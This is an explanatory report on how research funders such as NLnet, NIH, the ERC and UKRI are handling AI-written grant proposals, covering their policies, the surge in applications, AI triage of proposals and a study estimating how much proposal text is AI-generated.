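NLnet asked grantees with active projects to comment on its AI policy, and a little over 5% replied. According to NLnet's *Write-up on the GenAI Policy Feedback Session*, about half of the written comments were critical, and all of the critical ones were about the log. Grantees called it bureaucratic, impossible to keep in such detail and an invasion of privacy, and one compared it to live streaming a coding session. In January 2026, NLnet responded by letting grantees describe their AI use in simpler ways, such as in the notes that accompany each change to the code. But NLnet's *Changelog* (2026) records that the new version kept the log for proposals, dropped an exemption for minor uses such as spellchecking, and encouraged applicants to trust their own skills and write their own proposals.

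On October 20, 2026, NLnet (2026) published version 2.0 of its generative AI policy. Applicants may no longer use generative AI to write proposals, except to support accessibility needs, and grantees may use it only in a "read-only" way. Dubost and Mouhartem (2026) apply this rule to CryptPad, their NLnet-funded encrypted office software, in *Temporary AI Policy for CryptPad Development*. Grantees can't use AI to produce code, designs or documentation under an NLnet grant, but the CryptPad team can still use an LLM to scan its code for security flaws.

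Michiel Leenaars, NLnet's director of strategy, called the result of the earlier policy "underwhelming and overwhelming at the same time". NLnet had processed thousands of applications since publishing that policy. Leenaars described an "avalanche" of additional proposals that lacked maturity and relevance. He said the proposals involving AI were generally of much lower quality than NLnet was used to and demotivated the experts who read them. He presented the ban as a way to protect NLnet in its own field at that time, not as a recommendation to others.

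NLnet's account is the most direct from a funder that has tried both approaches, but it is only moderately good evidence that AI makes proposals worse. NLnet gave no scores and no count of the proposals that involved AI. Its evaluators weren't blind either, since the policy told applicants to hand over their logs. If competent applicants used AI without disclosing it and evaluators didn't notice, their proposals would have counted as human work, making the AI group look worse. People with weak ideas may also be more inclined to let a chatbot write their proposals. The complaint about workload still holds, because evaluators have to read hundreds of poor proposals whether AI lowered their quality or only made them easier to submit.

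NLnet applied the new policy to every call with a deadline after October 20, starting with those that closed on November 3. Applicants who had submitted AI-assisted proposals before October 20 did not have to rewrite them, provided that the project itself complied with the new rules. Proposals still under evaluation in three older programmes stay under the previous policy. NLnet had warned in September that stricter rules were coming and advised anyone planning to use LLMs to wait before applying.

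### China's rule against "directly generating" an application

In December 2023, a year and a half before NIH acted, China's Ministry of Science and Technology published *负责任研究行为规范指引（2023）*, its guidelines for responsible research conduct, which cover everything from choosing a topic to training students. One clause in the part on project applications forbids plagiarizing, buying or selling application materials, or having someone ghostwrite them. The University of Würzburg's *Chinese MoST* translates the end of that clause as "Generative artificial intelligence must not be used to directly generate application materials." Another clause forbids researchers to use AI-generated references without verifying them.

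The ministry treats an AI-written application as a kind of ghostwriting, which makes its rule more consistent than NIH's. NIH's notice covers only AI, so it does not apply to a PI who pays a consultant to draft a section, even though the consultant may contribute as much as a chatbot would.

Caixin reported the clause as a ban in *China's Latest AI Restrictions Target Scientific Research* (2024). According to Bela and Peng in the *South China Morning Post*, some scientists welcomed the guidelines, one out of fear that misusing the technology could "ruin" research students. The guidelines have less legal force than these reports suggest. The ministry's supervision department sent them to provincial science authorities for their "reference", according to the cover letter. Under the guidelines, funders should terminate projects or recover money when supervision finds a problem, but there is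 no specific penalty for AI.

"Directly" is about as hard to interpret as "substantially". It clearly covers a PI who submits an AI-generated application unchanged, but it may not cover one who drafts with AI and then revises. In September 2024 the research ethics committee of the Chinese Academy of Sciences took the looser view for the academy's own scientists and students in *关于在科研活动中规范使用人工智能技术的诚信提醒* (2024). The committee tells those who include AI-generated content in an application to take responsibility for it and declare it fully, and it opposes only the direct use of unverified AI-generated materials. This is close to the DFG's position.

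Of these rules, NLnet's comes closest to a near-comprehensive ban on applications that AI has substantially developed. Elsevier described the rules as a group that way in September 2026, according to Kristen Smith's *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds* (2026), but that goes too far. Elsevier also described most such restrictions as stopgaps while funders work out longer-term answers, which seems to fit NLnet's phrase "at this point in time".

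### Objections, and what the funders answer

Applicants complain most readily that they can't tell how much AI use is allowed. Niladri Chakraborty, a medical writer at Cactus Life Sciences, told GPTZero, which sells AI detectors, that the intent was right but that it was unclear what counts as substantial or how NIH assesses it. *AI in Grant Writing*, from a public health school's research office (research@BSPH), recommends caution because NIH has not published comprehensive guidance on using AI to write grants. NIH used the term again in May 2026 without defining it, though ORI is working on guidance.

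Leaving the phrase open has some merit. If NIH set the limit at 30% AI text, applicants would aim for just under that, nobody could measure it reliably, and the figure would have nothing to do with whose ideas the proposal contained. But a vague rule with severe sanctions mostly restrains careful people, who may give up uses that NIH permits, while those who never read the notice carry on. NLnet avoids much of this problem by banning AI writing almost entirely, and it expects the new limits to make evaluating proposals much simpler and faster.

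A clear ban mostly burdens applicants who write in a second language and can't pay an editor. NIH can answer that it allows editing. NLnet makes an exception for accessibility but did not define the term in its announcement. The exception would presumably cover a dyslexic applicant, but it is less clear whether it covers someone whose English is simply poor. NLnet's earlier policy had named translation among the uses it allowed with disclosure. NLnet could fix this fairly easily by accepting proposals in rough English and telling evaluators to overlook the language.

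Enforcement is the weakest part of all three rules. NIH says it will keep using the latest technology to detect AI-generated content, but it doesn't name the software or the score that would trigger a refusal, and it is doubtful that any detector is reliable enough for this purpose. NLnet did not explain in its announcement how it would recognize an AI-written proposal if the applicant denied using AI. Both funders can reasonably hope that a published rule will deter people who would otherwise use AI openly.

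It is hard to know whether it does, because neither NIH nor NLnet appears to have published a count of the applications it has refused for this reason. NIH's two figures, the 1.3% of applicants and the more than 40 applications, cover the period before the policy. A count would be informative even if it were low, especially if NIH also reported how many applicants had appealed and won.

In the meantime, universities do some of the enforcing. UCSF requires the PI to certify that the application consists of their own original ideas and that AI did not substantially develop any section. The university can rely on this signed statement if NIH asks questions later. Because NIH has not yet defined "substantially", each PI must decide what it means before signing.

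## Proposals to change how grants are awarded

In *Nature* in April 2026, Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon called bans on AI-written applications "impossible to enforce", as Times Higher Education reported, and urged funders to give the written proposal less weight. They would do this rather than try to repair NIH's rule by defining "substantially". Their argument also applies to funders that allow AI, because it concerns how much reviewers can still learn from a well-written proposal.

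### Why a good proposal now tells reviewers less

An AI agent can draft a proposal from a PI's papers and the funding call, then use examples of winning proposals to criticize and improve the draft. Rees told a webinar in June 2026 that the marginal cost of an application then "falls to zero", according to Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded* (2026). An agent could produce ten applications for a PI who has written nothing, whereas a chatbot used for polishing needs the PI's draft. Applications to 12 funders rose 57% between 2022 and 2025, and RoRI's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, a summary from Wilsdon's own institute, attributes a significant part of the rise to earlier AI tools. Wilsdon expects agents to increase the numbers further.

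When proposals take less effort to write, they also become more alike in quality, which Rees and Wilsdon call "quality compression". Suppose a panel can fund ten of 100 proposals. If 40 have muddled aims or an obvious hole in the method, reviewers can quickly set those aside and discuss the rest. An agent can fix these flaws without improving the idea. The panel then has 100 respectable proposals and must compare the ideas alone, where differences are harder to see. Rees and Wilsdon's data are consistent with this, since 5% of applications missed the quality threshold in 2025, compared with 20% in 2018. But 2018 was four years before ChatGPT, so some of the improvement probably has other causes.

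Rees worries that, in the longer term, reviewers will use the same agents as applicants. He argues that if agents trained on the same past grants both write and assess proposals, the competition will measure how well an agent can imitate what funders used to reward.

Rules on AI use don't solve this. Rees says that AI detection produces a huge number of false positives, so a ban can't restore the effort that writing a proposal used to take. Holding applicants responsible for their text works better against errors, but a PI can check every reference, disclose every tool and still submit a proposal that reviewers can't tell apart from 90 others.

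The argument is persuasive about the direction of change but may overstate how well proposals worked before. Yusuf (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, studied 2,267 recent applications to two British research councils. Two reviewers' scores for the same application had an average correlation of only 0.24, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Members of the final panels agreed more, but still only at 0.38. Panels were therefore already making fairly arbitrary choices among the better proposals, a weakness that AI makes worse.

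### Judging the applicant's record

Rees and Wilsdon's main remedy is for funders to put more weight on the PI, the team, and their previous and ongoing research. They suggest using AI to profile each applicant's publications, collaborations, range of methods and career, so that funders could shortlist applicants whose record is consistent with what they promise.

The European Research Council (ERC), which spends nearly €3 billion of EU money a year on projects that researchers propose themselves, already does part of this. It offers Advanced Grants of up to €2.5 million over five years to established researchers, whom it expects to have a record of significant achievements. Since 2024 it has also let applicants explain in a short narrative how each item in their record advanced the field, according to a case study by DORA, an initiative to reform how institutions assess research.

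Asking applicants for a record of past work has not kept application numbers down. Applications for Advanced Grants rose from 2,534 in 2024 to 3,458 in 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). A record might still help panels choose among applicants, but an LLM can improve a narrative about past work as easily as it improves a project description.

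The main objection to awarding grants on track record is that it favours people who have already had money. Trattner and LaRosa (2026), in *AI exposes what grant review really measures*, cite a 2018 study of Dutch research funding by Thijs Bol and colleagues. It compared early-career applicants just above and just below the funding line, who had nearly identical review scores and so should have been about equally good. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much further funding as the narrow losers, partly because the losers applied less often. The study did not find that the winners' later advantage came from research the first grant had made possible. It covers one country, but it suggests that a strong funding record partly reflects past luck.

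Rees and Wilsdon recognize this danger and suggest protections such as ring-fenced money. Rees would also judge a record according to career stage. Trattner and LaRosa reply that fairly allowing for career stage doesn't give researchers the data or equipment they need to build a record. A researcher who wants to study AI news systems in a language with few speakers may have no dataset and no partner, and may need a year to build the dataset and find a partner. Trattner and LaRosa propose small preparation grants, which funders would judge by how much uncertainty the work would resolve. These seem a sensible addition, though each would need an application too.

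### Meeting the applicant

An interview lets a panel check whether applicants understand the project they submitted. An applicant who pasted in a method written by an AI agent will struggle to explain why the team chose it.

The ERC has long interviewed applicants, a process its president, Maria Leptin, described in a letter (ERC, 2026). Each of the ERC's 91 panels meets twice a year in Brussels, first to shortlist proposals and then to interview the applicants and rank them. This worked well when a panel had 50 to 150 proposals, but some now have more than 250. The ERC has added panel members, but Leptin says a panel can only grow so large and discuss so many proposals in a week.

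Interviews come too late to deal with the surge in proposals. The ERC draws up its shortlist from the written proposals, so a polished proposal can displace a better but plainer one before the interviews. Interviewing every applicant would be far too expensive. Under its plan to change grant assessment from October 2026, UKRI would reserve interviews and other in-person checks for higher-risk awards.

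Munger objects to face-to-face panels for other reasons. In *Jubilee for Dysfunctional Institutions*, a blog post replying to Leptin's letter, he argues that week-long meetings reward charisma, encourage groupthink and may let members trade favours. He is mainly criticising the panel's discussions, but charisma presumably matters in interviews too.

### Drawing lots

If panels can't tell the best proposals from the merely good, a funder could remove the weak ones and pick at random from the rest. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants this way since 2013. Liu and colleagues surveyed its applicants in *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (2020). Random selection was acceptable to 63% of respondents for Explorer Grants, but to only 40% for other grants.

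Choosing by lottery among applications that pass a first check takes little time and can't favour famous names. The Dutch results support this approach because they imply that near-arbitrary decisions at the funding line already shape careers. The usual objection, published on the British higher-education site Wonkhe, is that a lottery doesn't raise the low success rate or give researchers continuity of funding.

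In a lottery, a PI with four eligible applications has nearly four times the chance of winning a grant as a PI with one. Once an AI agent can bring almost any application up to the threshold, PIs will do best to submit as many as possible. A lottery would therefore need a limit on applications, such as NIH's limit of six per PI a year.

### The ERC's attempt to limit reapplying

In 2026 the ERC tried a different limit, which affected only people whose earlier proposals had failed. It already made some of them wait before applying again, depending on their grade. At the first stage, an ERC panel gives a C to a proposal it considers weak and a B to a good one that doesn't reach the shortlist. On April 16 Leptin announced that every waiting period would grow by a year. She wrote that the ERC had already streamlined its procedures and asked researchers to consider whether their ideas were mature,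 but that such appeals had limited effect. She also warned that first-time applicants who failed in 2027 might be unable to apply in 2028 and 2029.

Times Higher Education's *ERC reverses rules for reapplications following researcher outcry* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers signed an open letter against longer waits before reapplying, arguing that they would discourage bold ideas and favour safe ones. This is plausible, because a risky proposal is less attractive if rejection also rules out applying for the next few years. The rules also applied to people who had submitted proposals in 2024 and 2025 without knowing that rejection could mean a longer wait. According to Science|Business' *European Research Council reversal follows a backlash against new measures*, the signatories mainly suggested shortening the first-stage proposal instead. This would save reviewers time on each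 application, but it would also make applying easier.

The ERC backed down on April 29, 13 days after its announcement. In its new letter, ERC (2026) kept the old rules for its main schemes and applied wider restrictions only to Synergy Grants, which fund small groups of researchers. The table lists the years in which a low score barred an applicant from the 2027 calls.

| Version of the rules | Score of C | Score of B |
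|---|---|---|
| Announced on April 16 | 2024, 2025 or 2026 | 2025 or 2026 |
| Starting, Consolidator and Advanced Grants, from April 29 | 2025 or 2026 | 2026 |
| Synergy Grants, from April 29 | 2025 or 2026, in any of the four schemes | 2026, in any of the four schemes |

ERC Plus, a separate scheme, also excludes anyone who failed its first stage in 2026. The ERC left the rules for 2028 open and did not rule out longer waits. AERG, the association of ERC grantees, welcomed the ERC's willingness to listen but saw the dispute as a sign of wider structural pressures.

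The next Starting Grant call, for early-career researchers, closed on October 14 with 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before. The ERC expects to fund 373 of them, or less than 5%, the lowest rate since the programme began in 2007, according to Daily Baltic's *ERC starter grant success rate set to fall below 5%* (2026). AI is only one likely cause. The ERC had also extended eligibility from seven years after the doctorate to ten, which let thousands more people apply. It announced this extension together with the longer waits, according to EU-Büro's *ERC work programme 2027*. It then dropped most of the waits but kept the extension, so nobody can tell from the total how many applications dropping the waits added.

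The United Kingdom's Natural Environment Research Council went further in July 2025 and stopped accepting resubmissions of failed proposals unless it had invited them. It has kept the rule despite complaints from ecologists who had won their own grants on a second try. A UKRI spokesperson argued that repeated resubmissions put pressure on assessors and had little chance of success. Wilsdon warned in Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned* (2025) that the harm from lost ideas and shortened careers could outweigh the rule's savings. His institute had found that projects which narrowly missed funding and won it later often did better than those that narrowly succeeded at once. A bar on resubmission therefore excludes some of the applicants a funder should most want back, and the exception for invited applicants helps only if reviewers recognize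 them.

UKRI also plans more limits on how many applications each university may submit. In one recent doctoral training call, an institution could lead only one. These limits shift selection work to research offices, which must first run an internal competition. *The challenges of grant assessment reform* (Salmon, 2026) cites an earlier UKRI review that found anecdotal evidence of universities choosing badly because they have less experience of selection. The limits also don't avoid the problem of AI-polished drafts, because internal panels have to read them too.

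### Money without project proposals

A block grant requires no project proposal. Research England, the part of UKRI that funds English universities directly, pays most of its money by a formula and ties none of it to particular projects, according to UKRI's *How we make decisions*. The formula takes account of the number of research staff, the amount and quality of their research, and the research income the university has earned. The quality scores come from a national assessment of past work, which took place in 2021 and will next take place in 2029.

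Universities get this money without describing a future project, so an agent has no proposal to write. But a formula that counts research income gives more to universities that already win grants, so it has the same bias as individual track records. Results from 2021 also affect funding for years afterwards, and universities still have to decide which researchers receive it. The United States would need a bigger change. Michael Lauer, who oversaw NIH's outside research grants until 2025, told Scientific American that federal agencies deliberately rely on small grants to individual scientists. He considers this one of the historical reasons that scientists lose time to administration.

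As a partial step, UKRI has chosen to make larger and longer awards for research on government priorities. Fewer competitions mean fewer applications to read, but each application matters more to the applicant. Hetan Shah, chief executive of the British Academy, objected in November 2026 that bigger isn't always better in the humanities and social sciences.

### What reviewers may do with AI

UKRI, which receives 16,000 applications a year, is also trying to find more reviewers. In a 2025 trial, it had applicants review one another's proposals (distributed peer review). This cut the time from deadline to decision by between 53% and 65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions* (2026), and UKRI is extending the method to suitable large calls. The number of reviewers then grows with the number of applications. But the reviewers are also competitors,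 and busy applicants have a reason to let a chatbot read their rivals' proposals.

Funders mostly forbid reviewers from using AI to evaluate proposals. The ERC's *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation*, issued on March 23, 2026, is based on two principles. Confidentiality means that a reviewer may not send any part of a proposal, including the bibliography, to an outside tool such as ChatGPT, and non-delegation means that a reviewer may not ask any AI system to understand or evaluate the proposal.

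The ERC limits how reviewers may use AI even when the proposal stays confidential. Reviewers who run an LLM on their own computer still may not use it for a summary that replaces reading the proposal. They also may not have an AI system draft a review for them to edit, or look for important points they have missed, because deciding what is important is part of the reviewer's job. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on the topic and to correct or translate their own review. They may also use a secure tool to turn their notes into paragraphs if it adds no judgments, although the ERC would prefer to receive the notes.

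The ban on using AI to look for missed points is the hardest to defend. A tool that reminded reviewers to consider the sample size might improve a review without replacing anyone's judgment. The ERC probably fears that reviewers would start to accept whatever the tool listed and that reviews would become more alike. It can't easily check whether reviewers follow the ban, since a program on a reviewer's own laptop leaves no trace the ERC can see.

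NIH bans reviewers from using AI to analyse or critique applications, and the ERC's ban also covers the task itself. NSF's rule against uploading proposals to unapproved tools mainly restricts where the text goes. A reviewer could therefore have an approved tool write the whole review without breaking NSF's ban on uploading, although applicants would surely object.

Three cases show how unclear NSF's position on reviewers' use of generative AI was. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Case Closeout Memorandum* on the first describes an allegation that a reviewer had used AI to write a review for NSF's graduate fellowships. In the second, the office received an allegation that a reviewer had written several reviews for a panel with AI. In the third, according to the office, the reviewer had reported his own AI use. Each time, the office advised NSF to clarify which uses it allowed, then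 closed the case without further action. It published no finding on whether the first two reviewers had used AI, and nothing about whether NSF discarded any of the reviews. The office seems to have treated the cases as a problem with NSF's guidance more than with the reviewers.

### AI triage at CRANE

The ERC, NIH and NSF rules address individual reviewers. In 2026 CRANE, a British research network, itself used AI to decide which applications people would read.

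CRANE supports cyber security research with money from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. On June 15 it invited proposals for pilot projects of up to nine months. It had about £580,000 to give and would pay up to £50,000 for each project. Each member could lead one proposal. CRANE (2026) let applicants use AI and held them responsible for the content. It said that it might use AI tools "in initial assessment of proposals", that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews, and that a panel would make the final ranking.

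Applications closed on July 31, and CRANE expected to announce the results by September 11. On September 25, Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported that an AI tool had rejected half of the applications before any person had read them. Academics were dismayed, and UKRI also faced criticism as the funder. On October 5, CRANE promised to reassess every application, including those that had passed the triage, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE had planned for projects to start between October and December, so the second review probably delayed some of them.

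CRANE could fairly say that it had warned applicants, but most people would have taken "initial assessment" to mean help for a reviewer, especially as the same paragraph promised that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews. If no reviewer had read an application, no reviewer could be accountable for its assessment. CRANE had also promised norms "broadly consistent" with those of the research council that funds it. UKRI forbids its assessors to use generative AI to understand, summarize or evaluate an application, so a reviewer at that council who did what the tool did would have broken the rules.

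The case is awkward for Rees and Wilsdon, who also want AI to shortlist applicants. They would have it compare each proposal with the applicant's record, which is harder to fake than prose. But applicants ruled out by software will probably care little whether it assessed their proposal or their publication list.

Yusuf's study tested six openly available LLMs on past British applications, and the best one's rankings had a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' average scores. If scores follow a bell curve, an LLM that accurate, used to reject the lower-ranked half of applications, would reject about two in five of those that reviewers placed in the top half. But the LLM agreed with individual reviewers almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.19 against 0.24), so a single hurried human reader might do little better. Yusuf suggests using LLMs to pick out the weakest proposals for quick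 rejection, a far more cautious use than rejecting half. The models in the study were small by late-2026 standards, and a stronger one would probably do better. It would also be a target for hidden prompts, which matter much more when no person reads the application.

UKRI is testing AI on old applications first. It and the UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on how to fund research, plan to compare AI's conclusions with the panels' decisions. Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a related 12-month project that uses funded and unfunded UKRI applications to test AI as a filter for weak proposals, a third reviewer and a summarizer of reviews. For live calls, UKRI is testing a first sift by its own staff, who can reject applications without sending them to reviewers. Trials on old applications harm nobody, but they measure only how well AI reproduces the panels' decisions.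 If reviewers agree as little as Yusuf found, an AI system could depart from those decisions quite often without being wrong.

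## How AI has affected the number and content of proposals

Rees and Wilsdon base their case for reform largely on a 57% rise, between 2022 and 2025, in applications to 12 funders that are partners of their institute. By 2024 the rise was only 17%, according to RoRI.

Most of that growth happened in 2025. For every 100 applications in 2022, the funders received 117 in 2024 and 157 in 2025, or growth of about 8% a year for two years and then 34% in the third. In June 2026, Wilsdon said that early figures for 2026 showed growth speeding up further, according to Times Higher Education. If AI is behind the increase, its effect was slow to arrive, which is plausible because Elsevier's surveys showed AI use at work growing quickly between 2024 and 2025. However, other things also changed in 2025.

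Times Higher Education describes the 57% as an average, but RoRI's summary doesn't specify whether it is the average of the funders' percentages or the growth in their combined total. The increases ranged from 14%, for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships, to 142%, for the EU's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships for early-career researchers, and with a range this wide the two measures can differ a lot. If one funder went from 10,000 applications to 11,400 (up 14%) and another from 1,000 to 2,420 (up 142%), the average of the two percentages would be 78%, but the total would have risen by only 26%. In the real data the fastest-growing scheme is also a large one, with more than 17,000 applications in 2025, so growth in the combined total could just as well be higher than the average percentage. It is safer to read the 57% as a sign that demand rose a lot across the group than as a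 growth rate to apply to other funders.

### Growth that began before ChatGPT

Christina Egelund, Denmark's science minister, told Science|Business that her country's public research foundations were "being run over with possibly AI-generated applications". She did not say how many there were, and several funders were already struggling with rising demand before applicants had access to chatbots.

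Applications to UKRI grew from 16,355 in 2017–18 to 29,927 in 2024–25, or about 9% a year, while the share it funded fell from 36% to 19% (UKRI, 2025). Applications to RoRI's 12 funders grew slightly more slowly in the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The comparison is rough because 53% of UKRI's applications in 2024–25 went to Innovate UK, its arm for business, and the number of organizations leading an application had tripled, so much of the growth came from companies rather than academics. Times Higher Education reported that the number of UKRI's funding decisions on research and innovation grants rose by 26% in 2020–21, during the pandemic.

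UKRI has since revised its figures to leave out ineligible business applications and most programmes it runs for other bodies. On the new basis, applications rose by 35% between 2019–20 and 2025–26. But the number that UKRI assessed fell by more than 30% in 2025–26, when it paused some calls, so these totals also depend on how often a funder invites applications.

Applications for the ERC's Advanced Grants were 42% higher in 2020 than in 2019, according to Science|Business' *ERC records increase in grant applications* (2020), so a one-year jump as large as the one RoRI reports for 2025 can happen without AI. The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF) examined its applications from 2011 to 2023 because demand had been rising for years, according to its *Rising demand for funding is becoming a challenge*. Its *Greater demand, fewer financial resources* reports that proposals for project funding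 have increased by 55% since October 2021, with faster growth since October 2024. The total amount requested rose by 69%, so the average request grew by about 9%. Inflation or more expensive research explains that increase better than writing software does.

Leptin (2026) did not mention AI when she justified the ERC's longer waits in *ERC President explains stricter application measures amid rising demand for funding*.

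### Fewer awards and more applicants

When funders make fewer awards, more researchers fail to win one and have to apply again. NIH publishes enough data to test how large this effect is. In the table, an R01-type grant is NIH's usual grant for a single research project, and the years are fiscal years, which end in September.

| NIH | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications for research project grants | 51,883 | 55,418 | 62,592 |
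| Awards | 11,052 | 10,265 | 8,161 |
| Success rate | 21.3% | 18.5% | 13.0% |
| Applications for R01-type grants | 35,072 | 37,478 | 42,022 |
| PIs on new R01-type applications | 30,775 | 32,526 | 35,214 |

The first four rows come from NIH's *Fiscal Year 2025 By the Numbers* (2026). The last row adds up the figures for four career stages in NIH (2026).

NIH made fewer new awards in 2025 partly because it paid for more of them in full at the start instead of year by year. Its spending on grants did not fall. The number of awards fell again in fiscal 2026, according to *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), a report from the Association of American Medical Colleges.

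Rejection alone can't account for the rise. About 79% of applications failed in 2023 and about 87% in 2025, so if the same share of unsuccessful applicants tried again, second attempts would rise by only a tenth. The effect would be larger if researchers responded to worse odds by submitting several proposals at once. Decisions also take months, so PIs probably wrote many of the 2025 applications before awards fell so steeply. The low success rate in 2025 is more likely to have increased applications in 2026.

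The last two rows show that applications for R01-type grants rose by 20% from 2023 to 2025, while the number of PIs on new applications rose by 14%. The comparison is inexact because the applications include renewals and several PIs can share one, but it suggests that roughly three-quarters of the growth came from more people applying and a quarter from each person applying more often. The growth therefore doesn't seem to come mainly from PIs using chatbots to write many proposals each, and NIH's limit of six applications per PI a year would have prevented little of it. AI may still have contributed by helping people apply who would otherwise not have had the time.

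### Researchers who move, and rules that change

*Is academic research becoming too competitive?* (Naddaf, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports that cuts to US science budgets in 2025 also led American researchers to look for jobs in Europe. This was a minor cause of the rise in applications for Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships. The scheme received 17,058 applications in 2025, about 6,700 (nearly 65%) more than in 2024. Only 1,238 came from outside the EU and its associated countries, slightly under half of them from researchers in the United States. Even if none of these roughly 600 people would have applied in an ordinary year, they would make up only about 9% of the increase. That count excludes Europeans who had already returned from the United States, but it seems unlikely that there were thousands of them.

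The Humboldt Foundation told Naddaf that its postdoctoral applications rose by at least 20% in 2025. Most of the increase came from India and China, and less of it from the United States. Researchers also apply because universities have less money of their own to give them. Christina Carlisi, a neuroscientist at University College London, said that a researcher without outside funding has only a salary.

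Researchers no longer have to wait two years after their doctorate to apply for an ERC Starting Grant, according to Research POP's *ERC Starting Grant Applications Rise by 60%* (2026). Together with the three years added at the end, this doubles the eligibility window from five years to ten. Applications had risen by 22% and 13% in the two previous calls, The Brussels Times reported. Another rise of 22% would have produced about 5,900 applications in 2026, roughly 1,800 fewer than the ERC received. The wider window probably explains many of those 1,800 applications.

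Some funders have seen no surge in proposals. The Research Council of Norway told Naddaf that it had not noticed any major changes, while its Swedish counterpart reported a significant rise over three years. Researchers in both countries have the same chatbots, so AI alone can't be enough to produce a surge.

AI has very likely increased the number of applications, particularly since 2024, but nobody has measured by how much. A funder could estimate the increase better by checking whether the applicants who declare AI use are also the ones who now apply more often.

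### How to estimate the share of AI text

Application counts don't show what proposals contain, and funders keep rejected proposals confidential. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026), published in *PNAS* in August 2026, therefore used proposals provided by two large US research universities. The data included every proposal the universities sent to NSF and NIH with a requested start date from 2021 to 2025, whether funded, rejected or pending. There were about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH submissions. The study also included all public awards from the same period, 57,000 from NSF and 74,000 from NIH.

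They analysed only the abstracts, using a method that Liang and colleagues had developed for scientific papers. The method estimates the proportion of AI-modified sentences in a body of text from the words that AI uses more often than people do. It doesn't label individual sentences as human or AI, which is much harder.

The first step is to identify those words. For NSF, Qian and colleagues took 6,000 abstracts of grants that started in 2021, before LLMs were in wide use. They had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reduce each abstract to bullet points and expand the points back into full text. They then counted how many sentences in the human and AI versions contained each word. They did the same for NIH.

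Suppose a certain word appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences and in 21 of every 1,000 AI-rewritten ones. In a batch of new proposals, it appears in 3 of every 1,000. If a share α of the new sentences came from AI, the word should appear at a rate of

(1 − α) × 1 + α × 21

per 1,000 sentences. Setting this equal to 3 gives α = (3 − 1) / (21 − 1) = 0.1, or 10%. As a check, 900 human sentences would contain the word 0.9 times on average and 100 AI sentences 2.1 times, which makes 3.

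A single word is a poor guide, because it can become fashionable for reasons unrelated to AI. Qian and colleagues therefore used a long list of words. For any value of α, they could calculate how probable the observed sentences would be, given how often people and the AI use each word. Their estimate is the value of α that makes those sentences most probable. Words that people and AI use about equally often barely affect the estimate.

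The researchers also checked whether changes in grant-writing fashion could have skewed their estimates. The estimates barely changed when they left out 139 promotional words (correlations of 0.95 to 0.97) or technical terms from AI research, which appear more often now because more scientists study or use AI. The researchers couldn't fully correct for newer models favouring different words from GPT-3.5.

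A sentence that a PI drafted and a chatbot polished has some features of both reference sets, so an abstract made up entirely of such sentences could get the same α as one with a few pasted chatbot sentences. An α of 10% therefore doesn't mean that a chatbot wrote exactly one sentence in ten. The estimate is fairly solid for thousands of abstracts together, but for one abstract of perhaps 15 sentences, it depends on a handful of words. Random errors in these single-abstract estimates usually make real associations look weaker than they are.

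### Closer to what the agency funded last year

The estimated share of AI text was stable until late 2022, then rose sharply in both submissions and awards, though it stayed lower at NIH than at NSF. Abstracts of grants starting from 2023 to 2025 fell into two groups, with estimated shares near zero and around 10–15%. This suggests that some researchers avoid AI when writing abstracts while others use it quite a lot.

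Qian and colleagues then asked whether abstracts with more AI text were less distinctive. They used SPECTER2, a program that converts scientific texts into lists of numbers that are similar for texts on similar subjects. They measured how far each abstract was from everything the same agency had funded the year before, then ranked it by that distance against the other abstracts of its year. A higher percentile means the abstract is less like the agency's recent awards.

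The analysis compares each investigator's proposals only with that person's other proposals, and controls for field, year and amount of money. Investigators who always write conventional proposals and always use a chatbot therefore can't create the pattern. The table shows the difference between an abstract at the 25th percentile of AI text and one at the 75th.

| | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of awards | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
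| Chance that a submission wins funding | No significant difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
| Publications from the grant so far | No significant difference | About 5% more |

The differences in distinctiveness are small. An NSF award that would have ranked 50th out of 100 ranks 55th instead, with 100 being the most conventional. The study shows that abstracts are slightly more similar to recent awards, which might also happen if applicants explained more clearly how their work fits the agency's priorities. It doesn't show replication, although Times Higher Education reported that LLM use had led to more generic ideas that often replicate earlier projects.

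The wording LLMs produce doesn't seem to be enough on its own to make abstracts score as less distinctive. Qian and colleagues compared the 2021 abstracts with versions rewritten by GPT-3.5. The science in each pair was the same, and on average the two versions were almost equally distinctive. This makes it more likely that the content of the proposals differs. Proposals with more AI text were also no further from the investigator's own earlier proposals. These researchers had mostly stayed with their usual subjects and moved towards what the agency already funds.

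The result depends to some extent on the reference model. When Qian and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 2, the results were broadly the same, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite the effect on distinctiveness was no longer significant. They suggest this is because most applicants in these years used ChatGPT, so GPT-3.5 is the best match for the text. That explanation is reasonable, but the finding on distinctiveness is still less secure than the finding that AI use rose.

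AI text also didn't make the abstracts easier to read. Abstracts with more AI text had longer words and sentences, which casts some doubt on the hope that chatbots will help applicants write plainly.

### Success at NIH but not at NSF

Four percentage points is a large advantage when NIH funds between 13% and 21% of applications. If AI caused it, a PI who avoided AI would have a noticeably lower chance of funding. The advantage would shrink as more applicants used AI, because the number of awards doesn't grow to match, and reviewers would still have the extra proposals to read.

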